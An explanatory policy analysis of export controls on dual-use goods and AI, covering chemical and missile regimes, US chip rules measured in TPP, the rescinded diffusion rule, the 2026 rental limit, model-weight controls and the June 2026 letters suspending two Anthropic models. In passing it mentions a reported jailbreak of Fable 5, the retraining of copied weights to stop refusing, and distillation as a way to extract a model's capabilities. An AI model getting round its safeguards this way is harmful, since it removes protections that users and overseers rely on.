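The effect of a notice also depends on members agreeing about what counts as a good reason for refusal. If the United States refused chips to a developer because it had made no safety commitments, and told Japan, Japanese officials might decide that the reason had nothing to do with the purposes of the group. They could then approve the sale without believing they had done anything wrong.

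Treatment of regime insiders also varies. The EU's standing authorisation, EU001, lets exporters send most listed goods to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Britain and the United States without individual licences. South Korea and Turkey belong to all three informal groups, but EU001 does not cover exports to them.

### Catch-all controls

Control lists always have gaps. A weapons programme can buy a pump slightly below the controlled size, or a product that nobody thought to control. Catch-all controls therefore require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use.

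Under the missile Guidelines, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the government tells the exporter that the item may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. An is-informed letter from BIS works the same way. If the exporter itself learns that an item is intended for that use, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence.

The Australia Group has similar controls for chemical and biological weapons. Wassenaar's version targets military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The Australia Group's rule against undercutting does not apply to catch-all refusals, so a buyer refused an unlisted item in one country has a better chance of getting it from another.

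Catch-all controls depend on how someone intends to use the goods. They would easily cover a developer training a model to design nerve agents, but not Fortress, the hypothetical buyer with the untested commercial models. To cover Fortress, a government would have to write a new trigger based on carelessness about risk.

### Acting without consensus at Wassenaar

For many years Wassenaar's members agreed on changes to the list at a yearly meeting, and each government then copied them into its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for instance, published the changes from the December 2014 meeting the following May, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015).

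Every change to the Wassenaar control lists needs consensus, and Russia is a member. The European Commission has cited reports that Russia blocked new controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Members can still agree on some changes. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the latest EU list includes Wassenaar decisions from 2025, and many recent changes across the regimes relax old limits, such as those on industrial lasers.

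The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, has tightened its rules more easily. It recently lowered its threshold for automated machines that make DNA and RNA. The control used to cover machines that could build continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases, and it now starts at 500.

Where Wassenaar cannot reach consensus, the members that agree have adopted controls in parallel. EU governments confirmed commitments to such controls in May 2025 and April 2026, and the Commission added the items to the EU's control list. These items include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and powerful data-centre chips.

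The United States acted in September 2024. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement on various quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items. It then created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items. BIS treats a destination in one of four ways:

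- If the country has adopted equivalent controls and BIS has listed it for that item, the exporter needs no individual licence.
- If it has not, but belongs to a group of Wassenaar members that excludes Russia, BIS presumes approval.
- If it is in a group of countries of concern that includes China and Russia, BIS presumes denial.
- For everyone else, BIS reviews the application case by case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides item by item which countries are eligible for License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). For quantum computers, seven foreign countries qualified on the first day and 14 by 2 December 2024, according to BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). For 3D printers that make metal parts, the count rose from two to five. The Netherlands was missing from the first table, but by December it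 qualified for nearly every item.

BIS also dealt with existing arrangements more clearly than the nuclear suppliers had. In most cases, foreign employees who had access to the newly controlled technology on 6 September 2024 could keep it. A company can check who worked for it on a given day, so the rule leaves little room for disputes like the one over China's 2003 agreement with Pakistan.

This exception is a better model for dealing with outsiders than the nuclear exemption for India, because a government can see what it has to do to qualify. Its effect on behaviour is harder to judge. All 14 countries belonged to Wassenaar, where exporters already had a presumption of approval, so adopting the controls mainly saved them paperwork. Many had already been planning the same controls, since BIS had negotiated them with its partners beforehand. The reward would be much larger for a country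 outside Wassenaar that now faces case-by-case review, but none had qualified by December 2024. BIS also decides whether foreign controls are close enough to its own, so a government that passes the right law still has to wait for BIS to list it.

Working around a member also makes compliance harder, because companies have to compare several lists that used to be nearly the same. Some Wassenaar members now restrict exports to one another, even though they still belong to the same group and nominally maintain the same list. The EU bans nearly all sales of listed dual-use goods to Russia, and in January 2026 Russia barred exports of several semiconductor materials to the United States, Japan, EU states and others, according to Life.ru's *Россия ввела запрет на экспорт ряда полупроводниковых материалов*.

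### How the rules compare

| Item | Commitment required | Treatment of outsiders | Who decides | Way back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention | No transfers | The treaty leaves no discretion | The buyer's state joins |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Membership of the Convention | No transfers since April 2000, with small exceptions | The treaty leaves no discretion | The buyer's state joins |
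| Schedule 3 chemicals | Membership, or an end-use certificate from the buyer's state | Sale possible with the certificate | Exporting government | The state issues a certificate or joins |
| Category I missiles and drones | Binding undertakings from the buyer's government | Strong presumption of denial, for members too | Exporting government | No fixed route; joining does not guarantee a sale |
| Category I production facilities | No commitment is enough | No transfers, even to members | Each government, applying the Guidelines | None |
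| Australia Group goods | Assurances about use, where officials want them | Case-by-case review | Exporting government, after consulting any member that refused the same sale | The buyer resolves the concern |
| Wassenaar goods | Set by each government | Case-by-case review under national policy | Exporting government | The buyer resolves the concern or finds a more lenient supplier |
| Items under the 2024 US exception | Equivalent export controls in the buyer's country | Presumption of approval, case-by-case review or presumption of denial | BIS | The state adopts the controls and BIS lists it |

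### Grading by danger

In most rows, the rules are stricter for more dangerous items, even when the buyer is the same. The Egyptian ink maker, for example, can buy one chemical but not another. A government could similarly refuse AI developers outside the commitments only the most powerful systems and allow them to buy the rest with a certificate. This would burden honest outsiders much less than an Entity List entry that covers everything.

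Chips are harder to grade than chemicals, though. Even a small amount of sarin is dangerous no matter who has it, whereas one H200 is close to harmless, and the danger comes from what a developer does with thousands of them. The grade would have to account for quantity and use as well as the product, and officials can misjudge both.

Technical limits also become outdated. The missile regime's founders chose a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range with nuclear missiles in mind, and 30 years later the same limits were blocking sales of surveillance drones. The members could not agree on new limits, so the largest exporter began to reinterpret the old ones. AI hardware changes far faster than missiles, so a limit on chips would need regular revision by a body that no single member could block.

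### Commitments by states and by companies

Governments make almost all the commitments in these regimes. They join the Chemical Weapons Convention, sign the certificates for phosgene, and promise not to re-export missiles. AI safety commitments, by contrast, come mostly from companies.

A scheme that copied the chemical rules would therefore sort developers by home country. Candour, the hypothetical developer that tests its models and publishes the results, would get no chips if its government stayed out. Fortress could skip testing and still buy chips if its government had joined but did not enforce the rules at home. The figures on chemical legislation suggest this second case would be common.

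There are still good reasons to involve states. A government can pass laws, send inspectors and punish a company that breaks its word, and it will usually still exist if the company is sold or goes bankrupt. A developer's promise to a foreign licensing office lacks that backing.

The Schedule 3 certificate is a possible compromise, since a state signs it for a named end user and a particular sale. A government could vouch for an AI developer in the same way, without first regulating its whole AI industry. Confirming where a shipment of phosgene went is fairly simple, though, and few governments employ the specialists needed to confirm that a frontier model has been properly tested. A government without them would mostly be certifying what the developer had told it.

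## AI chips: country tiers, quantity limits and approved buyers

The danger from AI chips lies mostly in their number, so BIS has had to decide how many are too many for each kind of buyer. In January 2025 it set country tiers and caps in the AI diffusion rule. In November 2026 it replaced them with a rule that depends mainly on where a customer has its headquarters.

### Measuring computing power

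The US has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised the rules. BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, but the bit length is doubled, so the TPP is the same.

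BIS measures an installation by adding up the TPP of its chips, a sum it calls aggregate TPP. The November 2026 limit of 12 million equals about 750 H100s, or about 380 of any chip with twice the H100's rating. BIS therefore doesn't have to rewrite the limit for each new product, but customers can have fewer chips as chips improve.

TPP measures how fast chips work, so a limit on it slows a developer down but doesn't stop a patient one from training a large model. Suppose a developer rents 750 H100s for a year and runs them at 40% of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It would complete about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ten times as many chips would finish the same job in about five weeks.

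### The tiers of the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, extended export licensing of advanced chips to the whole world, then relaxed it by country. The first tier contained the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could obtain chips for use there with few restrictions. The second tier, which faced limits on quantity, contained more than 100 countries, according to Focus Malaysia's *AI chip export limits may impact Malaysia’s data centre expansion*. It included Poland, Switzerland and Israel, although all three are close American partners. The third tier contained countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran and North Korea, which could not buy the chips.

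A buyer in the second tier had several routes to a purchase, depending on how much it wanted.

Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House expected this allowance to cover most orders, especially from universities and hospitals. According to JD Supra, exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s), and the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached its yearly maximum.

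Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national cap. Each second-tier country could receive about 49,900 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, between 2025 and 2027. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications. According to the White House's announcement of the rule, a government could double its cap by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

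Data-centre companies that BIS had approved in advance could obtain the most chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two forms of approval. First-tier companies could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Second-tier companies could apply for a national authorisation, which covered only specified locations. According to the White House, a national authorisation allowed up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the ordinary cap for an entire country.

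A company with a universal authorisation could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. For example, a German cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could install 250,000 of them in second-tier countries, but only 70,000 in each, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance. If it installed 70,000 in Malaysia, that would still exceed the ordinary cap for the whole country.

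### The conditions for approved data centres

Most of the conditions on these authorisations concerned ownership, location and protection against theft or diversion.

| Condition | Risk it addressed | Was it a safety commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | Control of the company by a barred state | No |
| Ceilings on the share of computing power placed abroad (universal authorisations only) | Too much capacity in less trusted countries | No |
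| Physical and cyber security at the data centre | Theft of chips or model weights | No |
| Checks on customers | Use by barred parties | No |
| Reports to BIS on fixed dates | Diversion, and breaches of the ceilings | No |
| Authorisation before some advanced AI training | Large training runs that BIS had not approved | Partly |

The last condition comes closest to a safety commitment. It was one of the acceptable-use policies and also applied to the approved company's parents and subsidiaries, according to a copy of the text on CustomsMobile. An official deciding whether to allow a training run could have asked how the developer planned to test the model. But the condition required only permission to train, so a developer with permission could still have released a dangerous model without testing it.

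The diffusion rule was a better-designed way to treat outsiders than the nuclear exemption for India, because BIS published the terms and any data-centre company outside the embargoed countries could try to meet them. But the rule rewarded companies for guarding chips. Fortress, the hypothetical buyer with a guarded data centre and untested models, could have qualified for a very large allowance. Candour, which tests its models carefully but lets staff keep the weights on laptops, would have been limited to small orders and whatever remained of its country's cap. A developer in a first-tier country that refused every safety commitment could have bought as many chips for its own country as one that had made them all.

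### Why BIS never enforced the diffusion rule

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to Pillsbury. A new administration had taken office five days after the rule's publication, and Morrison Foerster describes protests from the industry and American partners and allies.

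Second-tier countries understandably objected. Malaysia was attracting large data-centre projects, and the brokerage TA Securities warned that the national cap could delay new ones and limit the expansion of existing operators, Focus Malaysia reported. Because the cap applied to the whole country, a careful Malaysian company could be unable to buy chips if others had already used up the allowance.

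The rule's text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the announcement. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned companies not to rely on non-enforcement in their long-term plans, because the government could later have decided to enforce the rule. Morgan Lewis also notes that the new administration imposed controls and customer checks similar to the rule's, either bilaterally or case by case. A buyer could therefore still face these conditions, but could no longer look up in advance which ones would apply.

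In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 and those companies' subsidiaries abroad. This requirement still applied because it predated the diffusion rule and had stayed in force throughout.

The press also described a draft of a new worldwide rule in 2026, whose terms changed at thresholds of 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The highest threshold was about four times the diffusion rule's cap for a second-tier country. BIS had not adopted the draft by early December 2026, and the rule it issued in November has no such thresholds. A buyer can now order any number of chips without a licence if it is outside the listed countries and has no owners or large customers from restricted ones. The draft would have matched the risk better in one respect, because a company that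 orders 200,000 chips can train far more capable models than one that orders 1,000, whoever owns it.

### The limit on renting to restricted companies

The November rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the diffusion rule. It mainly targets the rental of computing power by restricted companies, meaning those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those that American companies operate.

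Suppose a cloud company has one data centre in Norway and another in Sweden, and rents 400 H100s at each to the same Chinese developer. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide 12.7 million, which is over it. BIS adds the two totals if the sites are "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. In that case, a supplier with knowledge of the arrangement needs a licence to send covered chips to them. If the sites operate independently, neither reaches the limit.

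On its face, this means a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without any site exceeding the limit. But the company would struggle to train one large model across the ten sites without connecting them, and connecting them might lead BIS to treat them as linked.

It is less clear how BIS counts several customers at the same site. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data centre, for a total of about 14.2 million TPP. Katten applies the limit to each company separately and advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group. By that count, none of the three exceeds the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds up what all restricted companies receive, which would put the data centre over the limit. The rule covers what a data centre provides to restricted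 "companies", which fits WilmerHale's reading, but the plural could also be loose drafting. Morrison Foerster lists the method of aggregation among the main issues for companies to raise in their comments to BIS. Until BIS clarifies the method, a cautious operator will count the combined computing power it provides to all restricted customers.

WilmerHale also calls the limit notably low, because the diffusion rule allowed small orders of more than twice that size without a licence. The comparison is slightly unfair because the small-order exception covered purchases by ordinary buyers and excluded the arms-embargoed countries, whereas the new limit applies only to computing power for companies from those countries and Macau. It wouldn't apply to a Swiss university that buys 1,700 H100s for its own research.

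BIS also considers whom the data centre's direct customer is working for. According to Holland & Knight, the phrase "for an entity" covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. If a Canadian firm rented 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a client in Shanghai, the supplier would need a licence as soon as it had reason to know about the client.

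The rule leaves an older control in place. BIS maintains that exporters have always needed a licence when a restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre. "Primary" means more than half of the total computing power. Nvidia seems to have applied a similar test earlier in November, when it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could have met Nvidia's test while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. On WilmerHale's reading, that data centre would now be about six and a half times over the new limit.

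The exception for commercial recommender systems applies only if the customer uses the computing power exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The supplier must also send BIS a report naming the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier has made. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show its customers. If it also used the chips to train a chatbot, it would lose the exception, because a chatbot generates new content.

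Katten warns that the rule may contradict itself on data centres already serving recommender systems. The introduction indicates that they may continue for only 90 days before they need a licence, while the binding text exempts them.

### What suppliers have to find out

A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 directly or indirectly own or control any of them. It can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking. The inquiry covers control as well as ownership, so it is wider than the 50% ownership test in the suspended Affiliates Rule. For example, a supplier who learns that a Chinese investor owns 49% of a customer and appoints most of its board must consider whether that customer's ultimate parent is in China.

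If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier faces either a presumption of knowledge or a red flag (the law firms disagree on which). This is so whether the data centre is hiding something or has promised its customers confidentiality. The supplier can still resolve the concern with evidence from elsewhere or apply for a licence.

The duty to get authorisation continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Spain buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and, a year later, rents 1,000 of them to a company from Beijing. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the data centre's owner or operator must get authorisation for it, even if a previous owner imported the chips. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement in writing.

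Data centres that were providing computing power above the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, and Legal 500 notes that the rule does not explain what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting when the 90 days end. This could happen to many applicants, because the ordinary licensing procedure also has a nominal limit of 90 days, and that period can be paused.

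If BIS sees a risk that specified items will end up in a restricted data centre, it can also extend the requirement to particular companies by issuing an "is informed" letter or amending the regulations.

### Five more countries, and the Emirates

The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which exporters need a licence. Exports to these five countries need one whatever the end use or quantity. BIS reviews each application case by case, and National Law Review (2026) lists the factors it considers: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A buyer can do little about the last two, so even a careful data centre in Thailand depends partly on the record of Thai customs officers.

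An exporter needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It must instead report its transactions every month, listing the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore bring 10,000 H100s into Malaysia with monthly reports, while a Malaysian company needs a licence for ten. The distinction makes some sense as a measure against diversion, because the US government can more easily investigate and punish an American parent. It also gives American cloud companies a large commercial advantage in these countries.

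The countries may respond with stricter rules of their own. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The countries have further reason to act because BIS can add more destinations to the list, and the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations where countries tolerate evasion.

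The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the United Arab Emirates much more favourably. In July 2026 it moved the country into Country Group A:5, which makes more licence exceptions available. Most shipments of advanced AI chips to the Emirates still need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. It requires no licence when the recipient and all the end users are on a published list of preapproved entities. This is a moderate form of approval list, because a company that is not on it can still apply for a licence and will probably get one.

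Preapproval covers only the destination requirement. If an approved Emirati data centre wanted to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its supplier would still need a licence under the worldwide rule.

### Approved chip designers

A company barred from buying Nvidia chips could design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them, perhaps through a front company. BIS therefore also controls whose designs the factories may produce and ship. It presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless the factory shows otherwise. The November rule removed two ways to overcome that presumption for designers from countries of concern or the five newly added countries.

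Factories and packaging companies now also need a licence to ship controlled AI chips to any destination, unless the chip's designer is "authorised" or "approved". A designer can be authorised only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a country in one of two favoured groups. Any other designer needs approval from BIS.

Israel is outside those groups. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers who do not already have approval, even though nobody has accused them of supplying China. Designers from partner countries avoid this drawback of approval lists because BIS accepts the location of their headquarters in place of individual approval.

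### How different buyers fare

The following comparison assumes that every buyer wants H100s and that none is on the Entity List.

| Buyer | Diffusion rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French developer buying 50,000 for its own use in France | No individual licence | No licence |
| Malaysian company buying 1,000 for its own use in Malaysia | Small-order exception, with notice to BIS | Licence, reviewed case by case |
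| American cloud company installing 60,000 in Malaysia | Possible under a universal authorisation, within the 7% ceiling | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Emirati company on the preapproved list | Small-order exception, licence under the national cap, or national authorisation | No licence |
| Chinese company's subsidiary buying 100 for use in France | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

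The new rule is less restrictive for most large buyers, but the Malaysian company is worse off than it would have been under the earlier rule, which Malaysians had complained about. A thousand H100s would have fitted easily within that rule's small-order exception, which BIS has now abolished.

BIS is also stricter about buying chips than renting them. By default, it denies a license when a Chinese company wants to buy even a few advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad. The same subsidiary can rent 700 H100s in France without triggering the new requirement, and BIS will consider larger rentals case by case. One justification is that a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but chips are hard to recover once sold.

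None of the differences in the table depends on what a developer does to make its models safe. The French developer would need no licence for its 50,000 H100s even if it had refused every safety commitment offered to it, because it is in France, has a French parent and uses the chips itself. Those chips amount to about 790 million TPP, 66 times the limit on renting to restricted companies. Katten confirms that projects in Europe may continue to buy American hardware for ordinary customers.

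Suppose a developer based in Hangzhou, China, tests every model for dangerous capabilities, publishes the results and withholds any model that fails. It wants to rent 800 H100s from a data centre in France. The supplier needs a licence for the chips because they total about 12.7 million TPP. The developer could cite its testing in support of the application, but Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what it will consider in these case-by-case reviews.

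### The defence of the November rule

BIS defends the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", arguing that companies should not be able to get around those controls by renting computing power in third countries. A Chinese developer who trains a model on 5,000 rented H100s in Malaysia ends up with the same model as one who owns the chips, so blocking the purchase but not the rental makes little sense. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to control rentals, but that is a separate matter from whether the policy is sensible.

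Defenders have a good reply to the complaint about the careful developer in Hangzhou. The rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from companies that a rival government could direct. If that is the danger, the developer's safety record has little bearing on it, because tests might show that a chatbot won't help a novice make a pathogen but can't show that the Chinese military will never use the company's models or engineers.

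They can also point out that a supplier can verify where a customer is headquartered much more easily than it can verify the customer's safety record. It can usually find the customer's parent company in a commercial register, but it has no comparable way to check whether a model has been competently tested. The difference is smaller when BIS asks about indirect control, or about clients for whom the customer is training models, because those facts can be nearly as hard to find out as test results.

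The 12 million limit and case-by-case review also leave some room for legitimate business. A Chinese company can rent several hundred H100s without a licence, and BIS may approve more. But a company can't prepare a good application without knowing the criteria. BIS has published the factors for the five added countries, so it could do the same for rentals and include the developer's testing among them.

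A defender could answer that French and European law govern the French developer's conduct. France is an ally with working courts and regulators, and the EU's AI Act applies there regardless of what the developer has signed. Washington has no similar assurance about a developer in China. This is a fair reason to leave France off the licence list, but it doesn't apply to other unlisted countries that have no AI safety law. A developer there that has never tested a model can order as many H100s as it can pay for.

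## Model weights and access to running models

Limits on chips affect which models a developer can train. Once a model exists, a government can also try to control who gets a copy of its weights and who may use it over a network. The United States wrote a rule on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it used a private letter to restrict the use of two running models, and their developer switched them off worldwide the same day.

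### Weights as a file

A developer stores a trained model as a file of numbers. Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per number, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes a little over six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

If a data centre diverts 1,000 H100s, an inspector can count the empty slots, and the new owner has only 1,000 chips. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The recipient can run the model without the developer's safeguards, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and make more copies. Officials can punish the exporter, but they can't reverse the export by recovering one copy, because they can't tell whether there are others.

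In its diffusion rule of January 2025, reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned cloud companies about helping to train an advanced model for a customer from outside the most trusted countries, since the weights could easily go abroad "due to their digital nature". The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, it had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to get one.

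### The classification for advanced weights

The diffusion rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker explains. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would take a year to perform that many operations, and 50,000 would take about two months.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, unless an exception applied. The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of its 18 closest partners. They could have received weights anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5 if they stored them in a building that met three security conditions from BIS's guidelines for approved data centres. A British company could therefore have run an American model in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would have needed.

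The rule also covered some models developed entirely abroad. If a foreign data centre used controlled American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, BIS treated the weights, including any fine-tuned or compressed version, as subject to US rules. If Fortress, the hypothetical developer with the guarded data centre and the untested models, had trained such a model, it would have needed a US licence to send its own weights to a customer in a third country, unless the customer qualified for the exception. No other US rule has come so close to controlling what foreign developers do with their finished models. A licensing officer could have asked Fortress about its tests, but the classification did not require testing.

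Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that BIS did not control open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg add that it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. If a Chinese developer had published a model more powerful than an American closed model, an exporter could have sent the American model's weights abroad without a licence. This was sensible, since a foreign military could download the open model anyway, but it made the level of control depend on the developers most willing to publish.

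Morrison Foerster reports that BIS never enforced 4E091, the classification for model weights, and removed it from the regulations in a November 2026 rule. The US control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights.

Some controls may still apply to a closed weights file. BIS can require a particular developer to get a licence by sending it an is-informed letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving someone the weights probably releases technology under the EAR. If so, a developer would also need a licence to send the weights to a company whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

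### Published weights

The EAR do not apply to published material. Harvard Law Review describes § 734.7 as excluding software that its developer has widely disseminated, and traces the exclusion to the First Amendment's free-speech values. US sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials". There is also a practical reason to exclude open-weight models. Once a developer has published one, nobody can contain its worldwide distribution, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

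There is a convincing practical argument for not controlling weights that are already online, but it doesn't show that the developer should have been free to publish them. A developer that refuses every safety commitment can publish its weights, and people in any country can then download them without an American licence. Under 4E091, a more careful American developer that kept its weights closed could have needed a licence to send one copy to a secure Swiss laboratory for safety testing.

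A government could try to require a license to publish model weights. But it would have to act before the upload, and requirements to get permission before publishing face the strongest objections under free-speech law.

### The letters of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

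Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. The administration says Anthropic didn't respond seriously to the concern, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role and said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

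At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's US offices. A French citizen studying in Boston on a temporary visa would count as a foreign person, but one with permanent US residence would not.

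According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Even a check that caught 99% of foreign users would have missed a million of them if, say, 200 million people used the models and half were foreign. Each one's access would have been an apparent breach of the letter. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and kept its older ones running.

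Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the company, officials had described, only verbally, a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

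This is a company's account of its own product, and the government does not appear to have published the evidence outsiders would need to check it. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in statute.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

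The annex worked as a list of approved buyers, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". He also noted Anthropic's promise to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models.

**30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which he listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

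- detect and address security risks associated with the models proactively;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

Anthropic said that it would begin restoring access the next day.

### Whether using a model is an export

When a user in Toronto sends a question to a model like Fable 5 and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce could require a licence for this exchange only if it, or something in it, counted as an export.

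The nearest existing concept is the deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the EAR treat this as an export to Canada. The rule exists because engineers can take home what they have learned. It applies only when the company "releases" the technology, so much of the dispute is about whether a model's answer releases the model.

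In three advisory opinions cited by Mayer Brown, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote computing was not an export. Companies rely widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. WilmerHale quotes BIS as reasoning that a company providing computing capacity does not send the user any commodity, software or technology.

Harvard Law Review adds two arguments from the text and history of the regulations. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

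Commerce's best argument for treating access to a model as a transfer of technology is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities this way. If enough answers amount to a partial copy of the model, the argument makes some sense. But people can also reconstruct source code with a great deal of work, and BIS doesn't treat that possibility as a release. Distillation would also be a better reason to restrict a customer who sends millions of questions than one who sends ten.

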